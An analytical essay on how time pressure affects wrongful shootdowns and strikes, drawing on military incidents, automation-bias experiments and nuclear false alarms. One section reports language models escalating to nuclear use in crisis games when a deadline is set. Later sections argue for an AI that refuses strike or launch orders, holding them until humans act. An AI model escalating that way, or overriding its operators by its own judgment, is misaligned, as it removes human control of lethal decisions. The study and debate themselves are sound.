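After the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. The programme built a laboratory with six workstations that imitated the control room of an Aegis cruiser and ran teams through simulated encounters. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, found in baseline tests that the existing equipment served even experienced officers badly in busy peacekeeping scenarios close to shore. They designed new displays around two ways officers seem to reason, by recognising a situation as similar to an earlier one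 and by building a story that accounts for the evidence. Both can lead to mistakes, as when the Vincennes crew built a story in which Flight 655 was an attacking F-14.

One military experiment compared the effects of training and stress on team performance. Training made a significant difference, but the results for stress were inconclusive. They are weak evidence against the importance of stress, because no laboratory can make officers believe that they are about to die.

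Kahn and colleagues, who compared the Patriot with Aegis, observe that time limits and stress can make people rely on automation either more or less than they should. Even if we knew how hurry affects trust, we would not know whether hurried people fire more, because trusting a machine too much when it advises holding fire leads to missed engagements.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on trust in such advice. Its participants, 9,000 adults in nine countries including the United States, Russia and China, had to decide whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five untimed practice rounds, each person judged ten aircraft, with either 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, participants gave a first answer and then received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst. The advice was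 right or wrong at random, and they could keep their answer or switch.

Participants switched in 23% of the rounds that allowed it. They switched about 3.4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined time limits with hidden parts of the aircraft, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the time limits. The estimated chance of switching to follow an AI's advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most.

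Participants also did little better than chance, correctly identifying an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft when guessing would give 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing loses little by taking advice, so much of the switching may have been sensible. The study reports how often people changed their answers, but not whether their errors leaned towards "enemy", which would be the evidence closest to our question. Even that evidence would be limited, because calling a picture hostile is very different from killing the people in it.

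*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were of similar age and had also attended university. The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of the easier rounds, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. When only rounds with wrong advice were counted, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. Military education is a plausible explanation, but the comparison cannot prove it because the cadets were volunteers from a single course and took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians.

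Both groups also appear to have rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but I doubt this shows that people distrust a good machine far more often than they obey a bad one. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, we would expect about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the researchers counted 516. They therefore seem to have included rounds in which the cadet's first answer already matched the advice. A cadet who answered correctly, received matching advice and kept the answer would count as having rejected the advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer, and the true rate of distrust could be much lower.

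They also cite the Vincennes as a case of people rejecting a correct machine, saying that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian. But people made the identification, so the crew had no identification from Aegis to reject.

### A language model with a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026), of King's College London, had three language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ran from surrender to total nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, but Payne scored the actions on a scale where 125 marks the start of nuclear signalling, 450 the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 total nuclear war.

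Nine games had no stated deadline and could last up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a final turn that the players knew about. In the open-ended games, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was usually passive, with a median peak of 175, and it lost every game against another model. In the games with a deadline, its median peak was 900, and it won 75% of those it played against other models. It used tactical nuclear weapons in all of the games with a deadline, compared with 17% of the open-ended ones.

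GPT-5.2 reached total nuclear war twice, both times by accident. Payne's rules gave nuclear actions a 5–15% chance of accidentally moving further up the scale. GPT-5.2 had chosen actions scored at 725 and 950, and accidents raised both to 1,000. Google's Gemini 3 Flash made the only deliberate choice of total war. In one game, GPT-5.2 warned in its written reasoning that "time pressure risk biasing assessments toward worst-case interpretations", but it escalated six turns later.

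However, the models in Payne's study could reason as long in the last turn as in the first, so the result doesn't show whether an AI checks less when it has to hurry. Under the rules, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory, and a side still behind after the last turn lost. A losing player therefore had no second chance, and no opponent could retaliate after the last turn. The deadline thus raised Cr, the loss from a false refusal, just as removing the second chance did in the invented drone strike. An escalation on the last turn may be a correct response to badly chosen rewards.

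Games with a final turn also involved dangers such as the fall of the regime or fear of a first strike, while most open-ended ones were about alliances and shifts of power. Payne concedes that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, though he thinks the models behaved consistently enough to point to the deadline. Half of the deadline games ended more than two turns early, which suggests that last-minute desperation was not the whole cause. The three models did not all react alike either, as the median peak for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was around 850 with or without a deadline. The companies have since replaced all three models, and a newer one might behave quite differently.

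A record of recent behaviour can make an AI too slow to expect an attack as well as too quick. Payne found that GPT-5.2's early restraint led its opponents to keep predicting restraint until it struck. In one game, Gemini's reasoning included the possibility that repeated empty threats were hiding a real attack, but it still forecast only a threat. Lieutenant Moncrief on the Stark made much the same mistake after months of harmless Iraqi flights.

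### Other explanations

Faulty identification equipment is a strong alternative to urgency as an explanation for these firings. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power, the radar that tracked Flight 752 was misaligned, and the Gettysburg's IFF system, which should have recognised the two F/A-18s, was not working. TWZ reports that the sailors on watch did not know this. A radar aircraft overhead also had radar trouble, and the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage until shortly before the engagement so that a helicopter could land.

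But the Gettysburg's IFF had failed several times on the same voyage without the ship shooting anybody down. An equipment fault usually causes a shootdown only when something else also goes wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that identification fails for one friendly aircraft in 100, and that a calm crew misses the error one time in 20 and a hurried crew one time in two. The calm crew then fires on one friendly aircraft in 2,000 and the hurried crew on one in 200. Hurry makes the shootdown ten times more likely, but perfect identification would prevent it with either crew. Since both contribute, it is more useful to ask which is easier to fix than which was the real cause. The answer is often the equipment, because a navy can't control how fast its enemies attack. The IFF problem also affected other ships, and the US Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since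 the Gettysburg incident.

Poor coordination also explains much of what happened. The Gettysburg directed air defence for the whole carrier group, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and took no part in planning the day's strikes. In Iran the operator's message never got through, and in 2003 the Patriot battery that hit the Tornado could reach its headquarters only through a neighbouring unit. This explanation overlaps with time pressure, because a crew can ask a question in ten seconds over a working radio link, but even an hour is not enough if the link is broken. Crews in these cases may have run out of time mainly because their communications were bad.

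The third difficulty is that we hear mostly about disasters. A crew that decides a doubtful track is friendly and holds fire leaves an accident board nothing to investigate. We know about the Patriot crew that spared a second F/A-18 in 2003, and about the captain of the USS Sides, who correctly judged Flight 655 harmless, only because someone else nearby fired.

Six incidents in which defenders shot down aircraft by mistake (the Vincennes, the two Patriot cases, Flight 752, the Gettysburg and Kuwait) all took place soon after an attack or when the crew expected one. This may be weak evidence that urgency makes crews more likely to fire, because crews with missiles ready are mostly in places where they expect attack. If they spend 90% of their time in such conditions, and the conditions have no effect, the chance that all six incidents would fall in that time is 0.9 to the sixth power, or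 about 53%. If they spent only half their time that way, the chance would be 0.5 to the sixth power, or under 2%, and the pattern would be strong evidence. To test the effect better, a navy would have to record every doubtful contact, including those at which nobody fired, and compare crews' decisions before and after an attack. The Aegis system already records much of the data such a study would need.

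### Which causes hold for people and which for AI

The evidence about people best supports the view that a short deadline pushes them towards whatever happens when they do nothing, whether that is firing or holding fire. This seems to hold only if the default is built into the equipment. When an officer brought the Patriot launchers to ready in 2003, the system fired because it required no further decision. The Stark's weapons would not fire without an order, and hesitation led to a missed engagement. Flight 752 shows that a written rule is much weaker than a mechanical one, since a frightened operator can ignore it.

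The Navy's experiment and the Army board's criticism of the Patriot crews' drills give fair support for the effect of training. The cadets' results point the same way, although they concern trust in advice rather than firing. A recent attack almost certainly makes crews expect another, but nobody has shown that they usually expect it more than they should. The effect of the deadline on checking is plausible but has the least direct evidence, because the experiments did not isolate it and several crews had time for a check they failed to make.

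For an AI, the default works just as it does for any other weapon, and no experiment is needed to establish that.

Training with too many missiles can make a system too ready to fire. Suppose that half of all contacts in training are missiles, but only one in a hundred is in service. The system sees a new track and puts the chance of a missile at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. Since missiles and harmless contacts were equally common in training, the evidence from the track favours a missile by a factor of nine. The true starting odds are 1 to 99, so the correct odds are 9 to 99, and the chance of a missile is about 8%. The system would fire at a track that is 92% likely to be harmless. Engineers can correct this with one multiplication if they know how common missiles are, but no one can do the same for a crew that has spent years on drills. Like the Patriot's Weapon Safe setting, the correction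 must change when a mass attack begins.

How an AI responds to a recent attack depends on what information it receives and how much weight its designers or its training give that information. Payne's games show that models use an opponent's record and can misread it, but not that a weapon's software would overreact to an attack.

Payne found that one of three language models became far more aggressive when the game had a known last turn. This is a good reason to test any AI that can refuse to fire in situations where refusal means certain loss, but it isn't evidence that software fires more readily when it has less time to compute. A simple, direct test would be to give the same system the same recorded tracks of missiles and airliners, with 60 seconds to decide in one run and 10 in another, and count both kinds of error. Testers could then repeat the runs with the default reversed, and again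 with a report of an attack an hour earlier. A system that fired on more airliners with 10 seconds than with 60, even when its default was to hold, would have the bias people usually mean by urgency.

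## Offensive strikes: what is lost when a strike is refused

In point defence, a crew that waits too long to fire at an incoming missile may die, whereas an attacker can usually choose when to strike. A planner who doubts that a building is a barracks can send a drone to look again this afternoon and, if it is, bomb it tonight, because the building will almost certainly still be there. Since a delay usually does little harm, holding fire is the natural default for an offensive strike. There are exceptions, and attackers have an obvious interest in claiming that their strike is one of them.

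### The duty to cancel

The law of war supports the same default. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Under Article 52, if they doubt whether a school or a house is serving the enemy's forces, they must presume that it is not. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but it accepts the duty to take feasible precautions.

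These rules also apply to defenders, since Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence". The difference is mostly in how much checking is "feasible". A planner with a week can check far more than a ship's crew with ten seconds.

Quéguiner (2006), who was a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, reads the duty strictly in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*. In his view, a commander in doubt must get more information before attacking, and bombing on mere suspicion is already a violation. The duty to cancel binds everyone down to the pilot, because those carrying out an attack may learn something the planners did not know. An aircrew that sees a red cross on a supposed command post must suspend the attack, report what it has seen and ask for confirmation, and it may not attack without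 that confirmation.

One of his examples comes from NATO's air war against Yugoslavia. On 14 April 1999, after aircraft had attacked a convoy several times, the planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces seldom travelled in such large columns. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes while a slower aircraft took a closer look, and called it off when they heard that civilian vehicles were among the military ones. In another case from that war, a pilot attacking a radar noticed a church nearby and steered his weapon into the woods after launching it.

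Like the aircrew, an AI able to refuse could suspend the strike, report and ask. It would be less reliable at judging whether civilian harm is excessive. Quéguiner discusses an order to destroy all the bridges over a river to stop an army. A pilot sent to one bridge can see who will die there, but destroying that bridge alone achieves little, so his strike may look excessive when the operation as a whole is not. Software on a single drone would have the same narrow view. It would have better grounds to refuse when it detects something the planners did not know about, such as a crowd sheltering under the bridge. Quéguiner thinks an attacker must at least pause in that case, whatever his orders.

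### What a delay costs

The refusal threshold depends on how the loss from a false refusal, Cr, compares with the loss from wrongful compliance, Cw. For an offensive strike, Cr has three parts. Let D be the number of people the target kills during the delay. Let V be the number it would kill after that if nobody ever destroyed it, and s the chance of a successful strike later. A refusal loses D in any case, but it loses V only if the later strike fails or never happens, so

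Cr = D + (1 − s) × V.

The figures below are invented. In each case a wrongful strike would kill ten people, so the thresholds differ only because the loss from refusing a strike differs.

| Target | D | V | s | Cr | Refusal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed building | 0 | 20 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Mobile missile launcher | 10 | 20 | 0.3 | 24 | 0.71 |
| Person seen briefly | 0 | 6 | 0.5 | 3 | 0.23 |

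Refusing to strike the building loses almost nothing, so a 2% chance of error is enough to justify refusing. Waiting may also reduce the harm to civilians. Quéguiner recalls that Allied bombers in the Second World War attacked factories in occupied countries when the workers were away, and that American forces in Iraq in 2003 tried to bomb cities at night, when the streets were empty. But a fixed target can still be urgent. An air-defence radar may shoot down aircraft that arrive an hour later, and a house where enemy commanders are meeting is a much less valuable target once they have left.

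The launcher is the opposite case, because it may fire and drive away before anyone can check it again. If the strike is refused, the loss is the people its missiles then kill despite the other side's interceptors. The threshold of 0.71 shows why attackers want a quick check for such targets, but it does not entitle them to bomb a lorry that is probably harmless, because the duty to verify still applies. Quéguiner describes faster procedures for "emerging targets", which appear too suddenly for advance planning. Citing Human Rights Watch, he reports that in Iraq in 2003 the estimates of civilian harm worked fairly well for planned targets but were often too hasty for emerging ones.

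The person seen briefly is harder to assess because V depends on a guess about what one individual would go on to do, and q, the probability that the strike is wrong, is often high. In 2003 American forces attacked buildings where they believed an Iraqi leader was, partly because of satellite phone intercepts. As Quéguiner points out, a phone may have changed hands. If a drone can follow the person for another hour, s rises and the threshold falls. This is another use for the "tactical patience" that Larry Lewis recommends for uncrewed systems.

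The formula for Cr leaves out what happens after the refusal. If the same staff repeat a mistaken order an hour later from the same file, the refusal only delays the wrongful deaths by an hour. Let c be the chance that a second look after the refusal catches a real error. Refusing a wrong strike then saves c × Cw on average, and the threshold becomes Cr / (Cr + c × Cw). For the fixed building, a second look that catches half the errors raises the threshold from 0.02 to 0.04. If nobody looks again, c is zero and refusing achieves nothing, unless the delay itself gives people time to leave.

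### The school in Minab

At least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, according to *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (Associated Press, 2026). The research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 dead, including 120 children, while an early report, *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026), put the toll at 175 or more.

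The building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard base beside it, but had become a school more than a decade earlier. Satellite images analysed in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) show separate entrances by early 2016 and an outdoor play area by 2017. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report that an intelligence analyst recorded the changes in 2019, in a tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody corrected its entry, and the images used for the strike were seven years old. American doctrine also includes an optional check on the underlying intelligence, called target vetting. It is unclear whether anyone carried it out for Minab.

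The role of AI is less certain than the age of the images. American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff identify targets. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model was part of Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. None of these reports shows that software, rather than a person, proposed the school. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review. Those officials listed over-reliance on AI as one cause alongside flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts, which is a weaker claim than the headline makes. A Chinese summary of the American reporting, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), adds that some staff at US Central Command expected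 Maven to flag outdated information automatically. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

Accounts also differ on whether anybody had a warning. An official told Associated Press that the people who developed the target did not know the building was a school. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that, according to three sources who spoke to CNN, senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence for the sake of "expediency". It also reports that the target-development platform itself contained such alerts. Both accounts could be true, since someone could be warned that a file is old without learning what has changed.

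The Pentagon opened an investigation in March. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reported in the summer that the results were still unpublished. President Trump told reporters in June that he had not read the report and did not think the United States was responsible. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth promised to release it "when the appropriate time is right", but according to O'Connor, the Pentagon had still not released it in late November. Most of what the public knows about the causes therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may be protecting their own part of the organisation.

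Even so, the school was a fixed building, so very little would have been lost by refusing. With the invented figures above, a 2% chance of error would have justified holding fire if ten civilians were at risk. With 157 at risk, the threshold falls to about one in 800. A planner might object that surprise matters on the first day of a war, because people leave their bases once the bombing starts. If that halved the chance of a useful later strike, Cr would be 10 and the threshold about 6%. That is still a demanding standard for a building that nobody had properly checked for seven years.

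A delay might have saved most of the victims even without a correction. The first bombs fell on Tehran at about 9:40. After hearing the news, teachers began calling parents to fetch their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that all schools were closing. One father collected his son and heard the explosions ten minutes later. By evening the building would probably have been almost empty.

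An AI that could refuse would not have recognised the school from the target database, which still described a naval facility. A list of protected sites might not have helped either. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that staff knew the military's no-strike list was out of date, and that cuts under Hegseth had stopped updates to it. But even without identifying the building, the AI could have refused because the images were too old, and continued to refuse until somebody supplied new ones. If CNN's sources are right, the platform already gave a similar warning and people went ahead anyway. Unlike a warning, which people can ignore, a refusal holds the strike until somebody has done the check.

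### A thousand targets a day

O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Maven supported almost all of the American strikes, according to Reuters reporting cited in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). At that pace, even a very good targeting process makes errors regularly. If one target in a hundred is wrong, 1,000 strikes include ten wrongful engagements on average. If one in a thousand is wrong, the chance of at least one wrongful engagement in 1,000 strikes is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, and 13,000 strikes include 13 on average. The attacker would need an error rate below one in 13,000 to expect fewer than one wrongful engagement in the month.

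The public figures on Maven's accuracy don't help to estimate the real rate. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which the system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Those data are old, and they measure whether software can recognise an object in an image. The error at Minab was about who was using a building, which the data don't cover.

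An AI that refuses some strikes could filter out wrong targets. Suppose that 10 of the day's 1,000 targets are wrong, and that the AI refuses 9 of them along with 5% of the good ones, or about 50. If a wrongful strike kills ten people and all the targets are fixed buildings, the nine correct refusals save 90 lives, while the 50 mistaken ones lead to about 10 deaths. Switching the AI off because most of its refusals are mistakes would therefore lose lives. If all the targets are mobile launchers, however, the same 50 mistaken refusals lead to about 1,200 deaths. The AI's error rates are the same in both cases, so a single refusal setting for a whole campaign would be a bad idea.

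The filter also saves work. If each second look takes two hours, re-examining all 1,000 targets would take 250 analysts an eight-hour shift, while re-examining the 59 would take 15. Without such a filter, analysts tend to shorten the review to fit the time available. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that operators already have very little time to review each target. He also thinks leaders have confused the number of strikes with military success.

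His second point affects V, the harm a target would do if nobody destroyed it. Attackers usually strike the most valuable targets first, so the thousandth is worth much less than the tenth. In July, according to Axios, the head of Central Command told Washington that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. As fewer valuable targets remain, less is lost when a strike is refused, and the threshold should fall.

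Speed can save lives on the attacker's side. The day after the first strikes, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba, and faster attacks on launch sites might prevent some such losses. That is a good reason to hurry strikes on launchers and the places that control them, but it gives little reason to hurry strikes on every other building on the same target list.

### When an attack becomes self-defence

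An attacker's claim that somebody is about to die raises D in the formula and pushes s towards zero, since a later strike would come too late. It also often lets a commander on the spot approve the strike, shortens the planning and lowers the confidence required. American policy for planned strikes outside active war zones has at times required "near certainty" that no civilian would die, but the standard for the Kabul drone strike of 2021, which the military classed as self-defence, was "reasonable certainty". A mistaken report of danger, even a sincere one, therefore removes the checks that might have exposed it.

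Early on 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. General John Campbell, the commander of US forces there, said two days later that Afghan troops had reported coming under fire and asked for air support. According to US Central Command's investigation, published in April 2016, the crew had taken off early because of a report of troops in combat, without a normal briefing or the no-strike list, which included the hospital. A data link then failed, so the crew could not receive the list in flight.

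The ground commander, who could not see the target, wanted the crew to attack a government building reportedly held by the Taliban. The gunship was circling further out than usual after avoiding a missile, and its sensors placed the coordinates in an open field. The crew looked nearby for a large building that fitted the verbal description and chose the hospital. When the aircraft moved closer, the sensors pointed to the correct building, but the crew stayed with the hospital as its target, though it had seen no hostile activity there. A minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to a headquarters that had the no-strike list, and nobody there noticed that they were on it.

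The gunship fired for about half an hour. The investigators concluded that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. They did not find that this was a war crime, because those involved had not known the building was a hospital. Sixteen service members received administrative punishments.

A computer can compare one pair of coordinates with a list in well under a second, so even in a real emergency there would have been time for the check that would have saved the hospital. An AI on the aircraft would have lacked the list, as the crew did, but it could still have refused because the coordinates and the description pointed to different places. An AI at headquarters would have had everything it needed, and it could have repeated the check during the attack. Médecins Sans Frontières telephoned the military about twelve minutes after the first shots, but the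 firing continued.

The Kabul strike followed a suicide bombing at the city's airport on 26 August 2021 that killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans. Three days later, after intelligence reports of another planned bombing, American drones followed a white Toyota Corolla around the city for about eight hours. A missile then hit the car in the courtyard of a family home and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the supposed explosives in his car were probably water containers. Associated Press, contrasting the case with Minab, notes that the Defense Department accepted responsibility in less than a month.

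The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and reported in November 2021 that he had found no violation of the law of war. He blamed mistakes in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias, in that the team interpreted what it saw to fit the threat it expected. The video showed a child at the house two minutes before the launch, though Said thought an observer could easily miss the child. He recommended that future teams include people whose job is to challenge the others' assumptions. An AI that can refuse might do that job if it forms its estimate before learning what the team believes.

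A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the claim of imminence matters. Suppose Kabul has 10,000 white Corollas, one of them carries a bomb, and the car under observation is behaving in a way that is 2,000 times more likely for the bomber than for any other driver. The odds are then 5 to 1 that the car has no bomb, so q is 0.83. The bomb would kill 100 people and a wrongful strike would kill ten. If this is the last chance to stop the car, Cr is 100, the threshold is 0.91, and the cost rule favours firing. If drones can keep following the car and have an 80% chance of stopping it later, Cr is 20, the threshold is 0.67, and the rule favours holding fire. The evidence about the car is the same in both cases, and in both the duty to verify the target would still forbid the strike.

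A machine should therefore make its own estimate of any danger reported to it. If the message "troops under fire" automatically raises its threshold for refusing, people who want a strike approved will soon learn to send that message. The machine could instead assess who is in danger, whether the fire is coming from the target, and what will probably happen in the next ten minutes. At Kunduz, no fire was coming from the target, which would have counted against the strike.

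### When troops really are under fire

Defenders of rapid air support can reply that soldiers in an ambush may not have time for these questions. On 8 September 2009, Afghan troops and their American advisers were ambushed at Ganjgal, in eastern Afghanistan. They called repeatedly for artillery and air support, but officers at a nearby headquarters refused or delayed much of it, partly because of new restrictions meant to protect civilians. Five Americans died, one of them later of his wounds, along with several Afghans. A military investigation found that negligent leadership at the headquarters had contributed directly to the deaths. The support would have been offensive in form, since it meant firing at villages and hillsides, but its purpose was to defend the troops under attack.

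In such a case, refusal does about as much harm as it does in point defence. If ten minutes without support will kill four soldiers and a wrongful strike would kill two villagers, the threshold is 0.67. If the doubtful target might be a hospital with 42 people in it, the threshold is 4/46, or about 0.09. An AI that applied the low threshold suited to a planned bombing to every request for support would repeat the failure to support troops at Ganjgal. Applying the higher threshold every time would risk another strike like the one on the hospital in Kunduz.

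A machine that refuses to strike a building could still support the soldiers in other ways, such as approving smoke to cover their retreat or fire on a ridge from which the enemy is visibly shooting. Each alternative that protects the soldiers reduces the loss from refusing the strike. The machine would have to offer the alternative in the same message as the refusal, because troops in an ambush may not get another chance to ask.

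## Nuclear orders: what a refusal costs and what a wrongful launch costs

A leader can order a nuclear launch before anyone has used a nuclear weapon, after sensors have reported an attack that has not landed yet, or after enemy warheads have exploded. These cases differ in what would be lost by refusing and in how likely it is that the order is based on a mistake.

### Three kinds of launch order

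First use means launching before the enemy has used nuclear weapons, perhaps to stop an invasion or to destroy enemy missiles on the ground. Leaders usually have time to think. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, contrasts launch on warning, which may leave only minutes, with decisions that leaders can consider for days or weeks. A wrongful launch would start a nuclear war. If a machine refused a first-use order, the country would lose whatever the strike would have achieved, but the president could question the refusal and repeat the order.

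Launch on warning allows far less time. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine takes less. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the traditional window for checking an attack and choosing a response at 15 to 30 minutes. The window is under ten minutes for hypersonic weapons, which steer around sensors and so appear later. Leaders hurry because the incoming warheads may destroy missiles still in their silos. But a country that does not launch on warning can still retaliate from its submarines, so Cr, the loss from a false refusal, is only what the silo missiles would have added. A wrongful launch would be a real nuclear attack in response to a false alarm, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile.

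Once warheads have landed, nobody doubts that an attack has happened, and surviving submarines don't have to fire immediately. An order to retaliate could still be wrong because the attacker was misidentified or the target is unlawful. The harm from refusing the order at this stage depends on whether retaliation would save anyone.

Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, adds the intermediate option of launching after the first detonations but before the attack is over. The United States does not say which of these options it would choose, so that its enemies remain uncertain.

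The deaths in this table are invented, and they leave out any effect on deterrence.

| Order | Time to decide | Cr | Cw | Refusal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First use | Days or weeks | 50,000 | 50 million | 0.001 |
| Launch on warning | Minutes | 100,000 | 50 million | 0.002 |
| Retaliation after impact | Hours or longer | 100,000 | 10 million | 0.01 |

The middle row assumes the submarines are safe. If the silo missiles were all a country had, losing them could leave it unable to deter a second attack. Cr might then be 5 million, and the threshold would rise to 0.09. Shanahan warns that AI could one day help an enemy find submarines, which would bring countries closer to this situation.

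The chance that a first-use order is wrong has little to do with sensors. The order could be illegal or disastrous even if the intelligence is accurate and the codes are genuine. Whether an order to launch on warning is wrong depends much more on whether the warning is true.

### How often the warning was false

After two false alarms in June 1980, Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that American officers had held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings from January 1979 through June 1980, and 147 more about readings that might have meant an attack on North America. Four times they went on to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The last step, a missile attack conference with the president, had never taken place.

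One of the four, in March 1980, concerned real missiles that the Soviet Union had launched for training. Another began on 3 October 1979, when a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, got the call at four in the morning. He later wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), from the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

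On 9 November 1979 a computer test put a simulated attack on the live display at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that tracks missiles. Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979) relays the account of the defence secretary, Harold Brown. He said officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, saw within a minute that the display did not match the sensor data. They judged the attack false in under six minutes, and no nuclear forces went on higher alert.

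Other accounts are less reassuring. According to documents published by the National Security Archive, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the warning appeared that an attack was under way. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes Robert Gates, later defence secretary, on how close the alarm came to reaching President Carter. In Gates's version, Odom woke Brzezinski to report 250 missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski believed that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was a minute away from phoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. Kimball dates this call to 3 June 1980 instead.

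The alarm of 3 June came from a faulty chip worth 46 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message with zeros where the number of attacking missiles would go, and the chip turned some of the zeros into twos. Strategic Air Command sent its bomber crews to start their engines, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Within minutes the duty officers concluded the data were wrong, because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and they differed between command posts. Three days later, while engineers were trying to reproduce the fault, it recurred and the crews started their engines again.

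According to documents at the National Security Archive, the bombers had to go on higher alert at any missile warning, however unlikely, because they might not otherwise escape in time. Starting an engine is easy to undo, so it can be the right response to a warning that is almost certainly false, but it still carries some risk. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see the American precautions and respond with their own, setting off a chain reaction. An official could only hope that Moscow had good safeguards.

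In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system mistook sunlight on clouds for rocket exhaust and reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, doubted that anybody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he told his superiors that the alarm was false. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) credits him with saving the world from nuclear escalation. Chatham House, however, describes a smaller step that could have followed a confirmed alarm, a preliminary command that readies the system to carry a launch order but does not launch anything.

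The analyst Pavel Podvig is more sceptical still. In an interview for Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), he said that the standard Russian procedure is to wait for actual nuclear explosions on Russian soil. He was discussing 25 January 1995, when Russian radar took a Norwegian research rocket for a possible American missile. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice never reached the radar operators. EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, reports that President Boris Yeltsin had ten minutes from detection to decide how to respond. Russian officers soon worked out that the rocket was heading away from Russia. Yeltsin said afterwards that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin that day and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. He rates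 the danger at three out of ten, although a former CIA officer called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age.

No leader ordered a launch in any of these cases. A machine that checked only launch orders would have had nothing to refuse, because people had already dismissed each alarm.

The American figures still give a rough idea of how strong a warning must be. If a real attack comes once in a hundred years, we would expect 0.015 real attacks and 147 false warnings in 18 months, so the odds are 9,800 to 1 that any given warning is false. Suppose also that satellites and radars each always detect a real attack, wrongly confirm one false warning in a thousand, and err independently. They are then a million times more likely to both confirm a real attack than to both confirm a false warning. A warning that both confirm therefore has about a 1% chance of being false, five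 times the launch-on-warning threshold in the table, so a machine should refuse. In a severe crisis, with a real attack a hundred times more likely, that chance falls to about 0.01% and the machine should comply.

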